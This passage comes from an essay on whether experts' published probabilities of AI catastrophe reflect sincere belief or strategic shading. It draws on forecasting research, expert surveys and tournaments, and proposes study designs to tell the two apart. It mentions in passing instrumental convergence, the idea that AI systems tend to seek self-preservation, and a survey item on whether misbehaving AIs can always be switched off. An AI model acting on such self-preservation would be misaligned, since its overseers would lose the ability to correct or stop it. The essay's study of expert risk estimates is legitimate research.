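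The survey has no individual forecasts from before the vote of what would happen if Britain left, so the paper uses forecasts published a few days after it. Its justification is that the average forecast was the same just before and just after the vote. A bank economist who sincerely expected a slump would also have kept her forecast for a few weeks and then revised it. The link with newspaper coverage is harder to reconcile with sincerity, since honest pessimism shouldn't depend on how often journalists quote a bank. But the most quoted banks could also have been the most exposed to Brexit, which would produce the same link. Because the banks' motive was financial, they were acting partly as sponsors, even if they used an advocate's method.

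The reasoning about untested options applies to both sides of the AI debate. If someone campaigning for a pause predicts what will happen without one, and she wins, nobody will ever know whether she was right. The same is true of someone who predicts that a pause would let China take the lead, if governments take his advice and don't pause. Both have the most freedom to exaggerate about the future they are trying to prevent. So when a campaigner for regulation gives a p(doom) that assumes no new regulation, it deserves more suspicion than her estimate of the risk under the policy she wants.

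### Party loyalty that may be sincere

Political loyalty can affect a forecast even when the forecaster isn't trying to persuade anyone. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, matched economists in the Wall Street Journal's forecasting survey, which prints their names, to their political affiliations. Under Republican presidents, Republican forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters did. Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025) puts that gap at roughly 10 to 15% of average growth and reports that the two groups made similar predictions under Democratic presidents. The Republicans' forecasts were also less accurate under Republican presidents, so superior insight doesn't explain their optimism.

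Kay and colleagues think the Republicans believed the forecasts they published. Growth is hard to predict, so forecasters rely more on their existing beliefs, including how much tax cuts help the economy. The two groups didn't differ on inflation, unemployment or interest rates, which are easier to forecast. Republicans also became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate.

Some of this evidence is also consistent with strategy. A forecaster who wanted to help her party would choose the number hardest to check, and would have most reason to inflate it while Congress was arguing about a tax cut. The symmetry under Democratic presidents is better evidence of sincerity, because a Republican trying to sway voters should have talked the economy down then, and these forecasters didn't.

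Ordinary households have even less reason to be strategic, since few can hope to change policy by answering a survey. Yet *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, a Bank of Canada paper covering 12 presidential elections, finds that their expectations for the national economy reverse sharply along party lines when the presidency changes hands, while their expectations for their own finances don't.

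If political beliefs influence forecasts more when the evidence is noisy, they should influence a p(doom) more than a growth forecast. Someone who distrusts large companies or governments brings that distrust to the question of whether AI developers will be careful, and there is little data to correct it. Two campaigners could then give estimates of 50% and 0.1% in good faith, each in the direction that suits their politics.

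### When campaigning lowers the number

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the official keeps listening however extreme the message. Real officials stop listening to messages they find too extreme, so a campaigner may have more influence by stating a number lower than the one she believes.

Suppose a campaigner believes the probability of AI catastrophe is 50% and an official believes it is 1%. He will adopt the number she states if he finds it credible, and otherwise stay at 1%. If he has a one in ten chance of finding 50% credible, his expected estimate after hearing it is about 6%. If he has an even chance of finding 15% credible, his expected estimate is 8%. She wants stricter rules, so she says 15%. An official who knows she is a campaigner and halves her number to allow for exaggeration will then end up at 7.5%, moving further from the 50% she believes.

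The best-documented case of experts erring on the low side comes from climate research. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared projections by the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Brysse and colleagues conclude that scientists tend towards the less alarming estimate, which they call "erring on the side of least drama".

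The record isn't uniform, since the IPCC's first report predicted more warming than occurred. Brysse and colleagues also concede that few comparisons of predictions with outcomes exist. They interviewed Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, who said that for many of the IPCC's scenarios the scientists' own best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". He attributed this to the danger of crying wolf.

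The scientists had seen the harm a false alarm could do. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. A Washington Times editorial accused NASA of wanting to create panic for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did form in 2011.

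But Brysse and colleagues think political pressure explains only part of the understatement. They argue that scientists also prize restraint and so demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions. Geologists, for example, resisted the theory that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs partly because it was so dramatic, though no industry or voter had a stake in that dispute. A scientist who holds alarming conclusions to a higher standard will sincerely believe a lower number, so this part of the understatement is honest error. Only the part Shanklin described, in which people published lower figures than they thought likely, is strategic.

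The fear of being mocked for a false alarm carries over to AI, probably in a stronger form, because there may be no survivors to blame forecasters who were wrongly reassuring. The preference for undramatic claims should affect university scientists too, but it should be much weaker in the online circles where p(doom) began, because high numbers are ordinary there and giving 1% may take more nerve.

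The comparison with climate science is weaker in other ways. Brysse and colleagues suspect that restraint is strongest in groups that have to agree on a text, as the IPCC's authors do, whereas a p(doom) is one person's answer to an interviewer. A joint report by many AI experts would be more prone to restraint. Climate scientists can also measure how far their past predictions fell short, which nobody can do for predictions of extinction.

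The closest parallel may be with people who decline to give a number. In 2007 the IPCC considered its models of fast-moving polar ice too unreliable, so it left any acceleration of the ice out of its projection that sea level would rise 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Brysse and colleagues suggest that refusing to estimate may be "the ultimate version of under-prediction". An expert who says only that the risk of AI catastrophe is "not zero" may be under-predicting in the same way, and for the same defensible reason, that the available methods seem too unreliable.

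### Claims of understatement in the AI debate

Some people who fear AI say their allies hide how worried they are. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Gabe, 2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, founders of the AI company Conjecture, claim that many people in AI safety think all progress towards human-level AI should stop, and put the chance that everyone dies otherwise above 10%, but don't say so in public. According to Leahy and Alfour, these people stay quiet to keep their ties with AI companies and to seem reasonable to politicians.

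They single out Paul Christiano, whose "silence" they call the loudest, and accuse him of hiding a view about policy. His probabilities were already public. A campaign group whose director also worked at Conjecture had been driving a truck around Parliament Square in London, playing a video of Christiano giving a 50% chance of doom. A reply that appears to be his says that he has never hidden his views and often points out that building AI later and more slowly would be safer.

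Another commenter put the risk at about 35% and thought that a regulator enforcing good safety rules could bring it below 5%, but warned that these figures were "not well considered". Someone with those beliefs could honestly support such rules without calling for a halt. In some cases, Leahy and Gabe seem to have inferred dishonesty from a disagreement about what would work.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, made a similar complaint two years later. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), he writes that people who work on AI policy are "far too cowardly" in what they say. He describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official expressed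 more worry about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

The guests in this story talked about a smaller danger instead of misstating a probability, so there is no stated number to compare with the one they held. If Soares is right about how often this happens, experts could be giving honest percentages when asked even though their everyday advice to governments understates their fear.

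Soares also argues that restraint fails as a tactic. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, to be much more explicit about extinction. The governor vetoed the bill. A friend who had helped write it concluded that it should have been even milder, while Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary industrial regulation. He admits that the veto doesn't favor either conclusion.

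In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one participant gave a sincere reason for holding back. The participant argued that, to someone who puts the risk at about 25%, a movement to stop AI could easily make things worse, so that person can't honestly just announce that it should all stop. The participant then admitted to having sometimes left out the wish that people "just wouldn't do this". This admission is more persuasive than an accusation because it goes against the speaker's own interest, but it concerns one person and involves no number.

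Leahy, Alfour and Soares all want others to speak out more, and Soares was also asking readers to preorder his book. They report private conversations that outsiders can't check, and nobody has counted how many people said one thing in private and another in public. Coxon's later allegation about Anthropic is consistent with their accounts, but it comes from the same small community, whose members read each other's posts and may have learned to describe caution as concealment.

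### Claims of overstatement, and charges against the other side

Critics often accuse safety advocates of exaggerating, but few claim that the advocates privately believe a lower number. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complains of "sensationalistic" social media accounts that demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Someone can do that and still believe what they are saying. Amodei also has a reason to draw the line between sensational and sensible warnings where he does, since it puts his own on the sensible side.

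Climate scientists faced the stronger accusation, based partly on an incomplete quotation. Critics often quoted Stephen Schneider as saying that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. Brysse and colleagues show that he was describing a conflict between being effective and being honest, and that he ended by hoping scientists would be both.

Soares's advice raises the same conflict. In the LessWrong discussion, he suggests that people who are unsure whether the risk is 25% or 90% start by saying that the race to build superintelligence is reckless, because they are sure of that. He adds that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't. A listener who hears only the statement about recklessness will still think the speaker is more certain than she is, even though she hasn't stated a false number.

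Opponents of strict regulation are also accused of understating the risk. Leahy and Gabe say that many leaders of AI companies say privately that progress should stop, but keep quiet in public because saying so would hurt them in the race. In September 2026 several of those leaders called for a slower pace. Their calls are consistent with the allegation, but also with a sincere change of mind after three years of faster progress and a summer of security incidents.

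Soares says much the same of politicians. He wrote in June 2025 that members of Congress had praised his book in private but none would endorse it publicly. If the praise was sincere, their public silence understated their concern. But he also mentions that people tell him officials are probably just saying what their listeners want to hear. A politician at dinner with campaigners against superintelligence has an obvious reason to sound worried, so her private statements may be tactical too.

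## Telling strategic reporting from sincere belief and self-selection

AI safety researchers give higher probabilities of catastrophe than most other AI researchers do. The gap could be just as wide if everyone were honest, because people partly choose their jobs according to what they already believe. But outsiders seldom hear what experts say in private, so people who suspect dishonesty usually point to visible evidence such as this gap. Some conclude that safety researchers exaggerate the danger, and others that people who build AI play it down.

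### How honest groups come to differ

People's beliefs can affect which field they enter, which economists call *self-selection*. This can raise a field's average estimate even if everyone reports their beliefs honestly and nobody changes their mind. Suppose that of 1,000 young researchers, 200 believe the risk of catastrophe is 30% and the other 800 believe it is 2%. One in four of the worried researchers goes into safety work, compared with one in forty of the others. The safety field then has 50 worried members and 20 unworried ones, and their average estimate is 22%, compared with 6.5% among the 930 people who do something else.

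The gap between two groups' public estimates is the difference in their beliefs plus any difference in how much they shade their estimates. A reader who sees averages of 22% and 6.5% can't separate the two. Equal averages wouldn't prove honesty either, since safety researchers who believed the risk was 22% could have reported 6.5% to sound reasonable.

Self-selection pushes risk estimates at AI companies both down and up. People who see no danger have one less reason to avoid the job, but some worried people take it because they hope to make the technology safer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because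 he thought AI needed real government oversight. If worried employees leave more often than unworried ones, a company's average estimate will fall even if nobody changes their own.

The gap also predates most of the rewards that might explain it. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012–2014 survey of 550 people with some claim to expertise in AI. Those in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. Few journalists were asking anyone for a p(doom) then, and safety research was a tiny field. Publicity and safety grants are therefore unlikely to have created the gap, though they may have widened it since.

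### Exposure to the arguments

Experts may also disagree because only some of them have studied the case for worrying. Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. He asked how well they knew certain technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He promised not to collect personal information, and he didn't ask for probabilities.

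| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

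Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, although only industry staff work for companies that sell AI. Self-interest should show most clearly in the last row, which covers whether safety researchers' jobs are worthwhile. Yet the three groups nearly agreed, and industry staff defended safety work slightly more strongly than safety researchers did.

These averages come from very few people. Every figure in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, so the column probably represents seven respondents. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that also funded his study. He acknowledges that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

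Field also found that respondents who were less familiar with the research tended to be more sceptical. About 63% had never heard of, or had only heard of, *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Among people who knew the term *scalable oversight*, meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

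The cause could also run the other way. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think the subject is silly. Similarly, people who know a lot of astrological terms are more likely to believe in astrology, but that doesn't show that learning the terms would persuade astronomers.

One part of Field's survey can help separate these explanations because it randomly assigned each participant one of four passages that took less than five minutes to read. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Participants' answers shifted slightly towards concern afterwards, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. The experiment counts against the idea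 that a brief introduction would convert sceptics, but it didn't test the effect of longer study.

### A tournament that didn't produce agreement

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 exposed people to opposing arguments for much longer. According to Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, about 170 people took part, half of them superforecasters and half specialists in the dangers under discussion. They typically spent dozens of hours debating 59 questions.

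Each participant first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in a group of only superforecasters or only specialists and forecast again. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the participants debated and forecast again. Finally, participants saw other groups' arguments and could revise their forecasts once more. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and used reciprocal scoring for some of the others.

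The pandemic figures below are the final medians that Clancy reprints. The AI figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on the tournament.

| Event by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen that nobody engineered kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 8.14% | 3.62% | 2.2 |
| An engineered pathogen does so | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
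| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

After months of debate, specialists' estimates of AI risk were still almost eight times those of superforecasters. Debate should have closed most of that gap if superforecasters had given low numbers only because they hadn't heard the arguments. The gap is also some evidence against the view that specialists would lower their estimates once they met good forecasters.

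The first row suggests another sincere explanation, that some people are more pessimistic about everything. A specialist who inflates the danger from AI to help her field gains nothing by also inflating the danger from a natural virus. Yet the specialists' estimate for a natural virus was also more than twice the superforecasters'. If general pessimism multiplied all the specialists' estimates by 2.2, a factor of about 3.5 would remain to be explained for AI. This adjustment is rough, because the specialists worked on several dangers, and those who knew most about pandemics were not necessarily those who worried most about AI.

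Experts in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were also pessimistic about a wide range of AI risks, giving 18 of 24 a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Assuming pragmatic safeguards, they still put five risks above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, which have little to do with machines escaping control. But the study counted $100 billion of losses as catastrophic, so an expert could give high estimates without being especially pessimistic.

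If specialists exaggerate when nobody will check, their estimates should be closer to the superforecasters' on tournament questions that carried a prize than on those that didn't. But for an engineered pandemic by 2030, the specialists gave 1.22% and the superforecasters 0.25%, a ratio of almost five, which is larger than the ratio for 2100. This fits sincere disagreement better than strategic exaggeration, but the evidence is weak because a scoring rule like Brier's barely penalises saying 1% instead of 0.25%.

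Clancy worked for the safety funder Open Philanthropy when he wrote the paper. He calls the tournament's forecasts the best available on biological catastrophes and leans towards the superforecasters' lower ones. A critic of safety funders would have expected him to prefer the higher forecasts, though the paper is about biology, not AI.

### What AI researchers say when nobody prints their names

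Most AI researchers are neither safety specialists nor superforecasters. AI Impacts has surveyed them since 2016 and publishes their answers anonymously. The main question in the 2023 round, reproduced in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), was how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

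The median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts ran its fourth round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the same general question, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

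The survey respondents answered 21 months before Hubinger's post, so the median answer among published researchers was already 10% when he wrote "above 10%". However, his figure was for extinction within a decade, while the survey also included permanent disempowerment and set no deadline.

The 10% median isn't evidence that anyone copied a published figure. Kauk put the same question to 241 large language models, whose answers he thinks probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls. The models' median was also 10%, but the standard deviation of their answers was only 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the 2023 researchers. If the researchers had mostly repeated what they had read, their answers would probably have varied less.

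Small changes in wording can shift estimates as much as a motive to misreport could. In the 2023 round, the median was 5% on the general question but 10% on a version that asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, and none had anything to gain from the inconsistency.

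Researchers' other answers don't fit a campaign to slow AI down. AI Impacts asked them which pace of global AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. In the same survey, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. If most of that 51% had inflated their estimates to win restrictions, more respondents would probably have chosen a slower pace.

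Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio points out that this is compatible with the earlier results, since a person can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

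The difference affects how the press should use such polls. A headline writer could use the London result to say that almost no researchers worry about extinction, or the AI Impacts result to say that half of them consider it a serious possibility, even if respondents to both surveys answered honestly.

### Who chose to answer

Critics of AI Impacts object to its connections and its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with available resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. It also argues that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI might cause it.

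A funder can influence which questions 1,580 people see, though it can't write their answers. Polls by other organisations provide a partial check. The technology news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. The poll was small, but it came from a different kind of organisation and its result is close to AI Impacts' 51%. It also followed a month of headlines about Hubinger and Coxon, which evidently hadn't pushed the share far above its 2024 level.

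The low response rate is a harder problem. If researchers who give 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the others, their share among everyone invited would be about 34%, not 51%. If they were five times as likely, it would be 17%. Researchers who consider the subject absurd may well delete the email, but so may those who find it upsetting or are too busy building models.

AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is, and concedes that its own terse account of the 2022 round may have contributed. The published version of the 2023 survey, co-written by Korzekwa of AI Impacts, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. An earlier version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports a sample of 2,778 researchers.

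That check is useful if the groups differ in how worried they are. But it can't rule out the bias critics fear most, because the researchers can look up where nonrespondents have published but not what they believe about extinction. A better check would be to choose a few hundred people at random, pay them enough that nearly all respond, and compare their answers with the main survey's.

Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts survey, because those companies publish less and less in the venues from which it draws its sample. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether staff at those companies believe something different from what their executives say in public.

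Employer pressure can't easily explain the highest answers in another poll. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, gave the most pessimistic answers, 60 to 80%. The three may have persuaded one another, deferred to one another or reached the same view separately. Other participants said the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number.

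### What anonymity can reveal

An anonymous forecast can't win its author a promotion or a television interview. If forecasters shade their numbers for such rewards, anonymous forecasts should differ from signed ones. They should be more spread out if forecasters herd when signing their names, and less extreme if they exaggerate.

Economists' forecasts were more dispersed in the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters than in a survey that printed names. Taken alone, this suggests that forecasters stay closer to the consensus when readers can identify them. But economists who signed their forecasts in Business Week seemed to exaggerate their differences from the consensus. The anonymous and named surveys also have different participants, and one group may simply disagree more. Respondents to the anonymous survey probably submit the same forecasts they make public,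 so anonymity may make little difference.

An AI expert who has given a p(doom) in ten interviews will probably repeat it in an anonymous survey, out of habit or because she has come to believe it. The method should work better with people who have never given one publicly, such as most of AI Impacts' respondents.

A campaigner who wants governments to act would also like the survey's headline figure to be high, even if her answer is anonymous. Changing that answer from 10% to 100% would raise the average of 1,489 responses by only 0.06 percentage points and would probably not move the median. But people who enjoy expressing a view may not consider how little effect one answer has.

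### The missing poll of laboratory staff

An anonymous poll of staff at the leading laboratories would be the obvious test of Jacob Coxon's claim about his former colleagues. A search found no published poll of that kind that asks for a p(doom). There are only a handful of signed or pooled estimates from people who agreed to give them.

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has recorded video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about half and compared it to tossing a coin. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he did not give a time limit. The same paper relays a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

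That condition matters when comparing Williams with anonymous researchers, whose survey question didn't specify any assumption about regulation. A reader of Hanania's article commented that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, an optimist and a pessimist might agree about what would happen without rules and disagree only about whether rules are coming.

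SMARTmania reports that Palisade admits its interviewees aren't representative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It had published 12 of its 22 interviews, which adds another stage of selection. Each stage could raise the average estimate even if all 22 people were honest. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, but viewers can't tell from her warning in which direction to correct.

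These named insiders gave estimates at or well above the anonymous researchers' median, not the lower numbers one might expect if laboratory staff in general hid their fear. But employees who hide their fear don't volunteer for such interviews, so we can't use the series to estimate how many there are.

An older Effective Altruism Forum post, *existential risk from ai survey results*, pooled the answers of 44 people. A commenter was surprised that the results ranked approximately fourth highest among about 15 earlier estimates. The high ranking could mean that people were franker in a pooled survey than in public. It could also mean that the survey reached an unusually worried group, and the commenter had correctly predicted that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, would give much higher estimates than everyone else.

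### Asking the same person twice

Self-selection is always a possible explanation when researchers compare groups, but not when they compare two answers from the same person, whose background, training and temperament are the same both times. In the simplest design, a researcher asks each expert for a probability twice, once with a promise of anonymity and once for publication under the expert's name.

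This design also needs far fewer people. In the 2023 survey, researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 points. With that spread, a study comparing a named group with a separate anonymous group would need about 330 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. If the same people answer both ways, and the changes in their answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the study would need only about 30 people in total.

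A researcher who asks the same people for an estimate twice, once anonymously and once by name, should leave several months between the two questions so that people don't repeat their first answer from memory. She should also ask half of the group anonymously first and the other half by name first, so that if news of a laboratory accident raises everybody's estimate in between, it affects both kinds of answer equally.

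Employees may not believe a promise of anonymity, particularly at a company with few safety researchers. *Randomised response* protects them even from the person running the survey. Suppose 200 employees each toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and those who get tails say truthfully whether they put the risk above 10%. Nobody can tell whether any particular "yes" came from the coin. If 140 people answer "yes", about 100 of them did so because of the coin. The other 40 came from the roughly 100 who answered truthfully, so about 40% of the staff put the risk above 10%. If only 15% of the same staff will say so publicly, the other 25% are either understating their estimates in public or not giving any.

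### Following people through a change of job

When an expert changes employer, her incentives change but most other things about her don't. If she put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% while working at an AI company and at 15% the week after she left, her job may have led her to understate it. But people often leave because they have changed their minds, and she may have resigned because her own estimate had already risen.

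Asking her anonymously before and after the move would distinguish the two. It would also show whether she was now exaggerating for a new audience, such as an advocacy group's readers.

| Public answer in the old job | Anonymous answer in the old job | Public answer after leaving | Anonymous answer after leaving | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 15% | 15% | She shaded down while employed |
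| 5% | 5% | 15% | 15% | She changed her mind |
| 5% | 5% | 15% | 5% | She shades up for her new audience |

The public record contains only the first and third of these answers, and often lacks even those. For example, in 2023, after leaving OpenAI, Paul Christiano gave the probabilities of 20% and 50% described earlier. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit arm. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, quotes him that week as saying that he now saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

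An employer's interest should have made him more reassuring, and it evidently didn't. But he gave no new number to compare with the old ones, and a member of a non-profit board isn't in an employee's position. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face that summer would also have alarmed him in any job. LeCun's move from Meta to his own company doesn't help separate strategic reporting from sincere belief either. He remained dismissive of the danger, but both jobs depend on AI development continuing.

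The most useful job changes would be those unrelated to a person's beliefs, such as when a company closes a laboratory or dismisses a whole team to save money. A researcher who had surveyed the team beforehand could check whether its members' public estimates changed once they no longer had an employer to please.

### Choosing the audience by lot

Randomly assigning each expert an audience comes closest to isolating a motive. The organiser tells each expert who will receive her named answer, such as a panel of safety researchers, a committee of sceptical computer scientists or a minister drafting a law, and then sends it there. The organiser tells a control group that nobody will see individual answers.

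Each mechanism predicts a different pattern. An expert who wants to seem well informed will move her estimate towards what her assigned readers expect. In the earlier example, someone who believed 5% would tell the concerned specialists about 10% and the sceptics 0.8%, a difference large enough for a small experiment to detect. A campaigner will shade her estimate most for the minister, who can act on it. An employee worried about her company's reaction will shade hers when her manager is among the readers. An honest expert will give all readers roughly the same probability.

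The organiser of this kind of experiment would have to define the outcome and the deadline identically for everyone. Otherwise, an expert might reasonably assume that a safety panel is asking about extinction and a minister about any large disaster, and so give different numbers for different events.

A search found no published study that has used any of these three designs on AI experts. Meloso and colleagues randomly varied the judges in their experiment with coloured balls, but their participants were not AI experts and the correct answer was revealed in every round. Field randomly varied what experts read, which tests whether arguments change their beliefs, not whether they report differently to different audiences. The tournament varied neither the audience nor the reading material.

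The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys experts and could run this test. *Bloomberg*, on Insider.gr, calls its polls the best attempt at predicting AI that it knows of. The institute could ask a random half of the experts for permission to publish a p(doom) under their names, tell the other half that theirs will stay anonymous, and swap the two halves a few months later.
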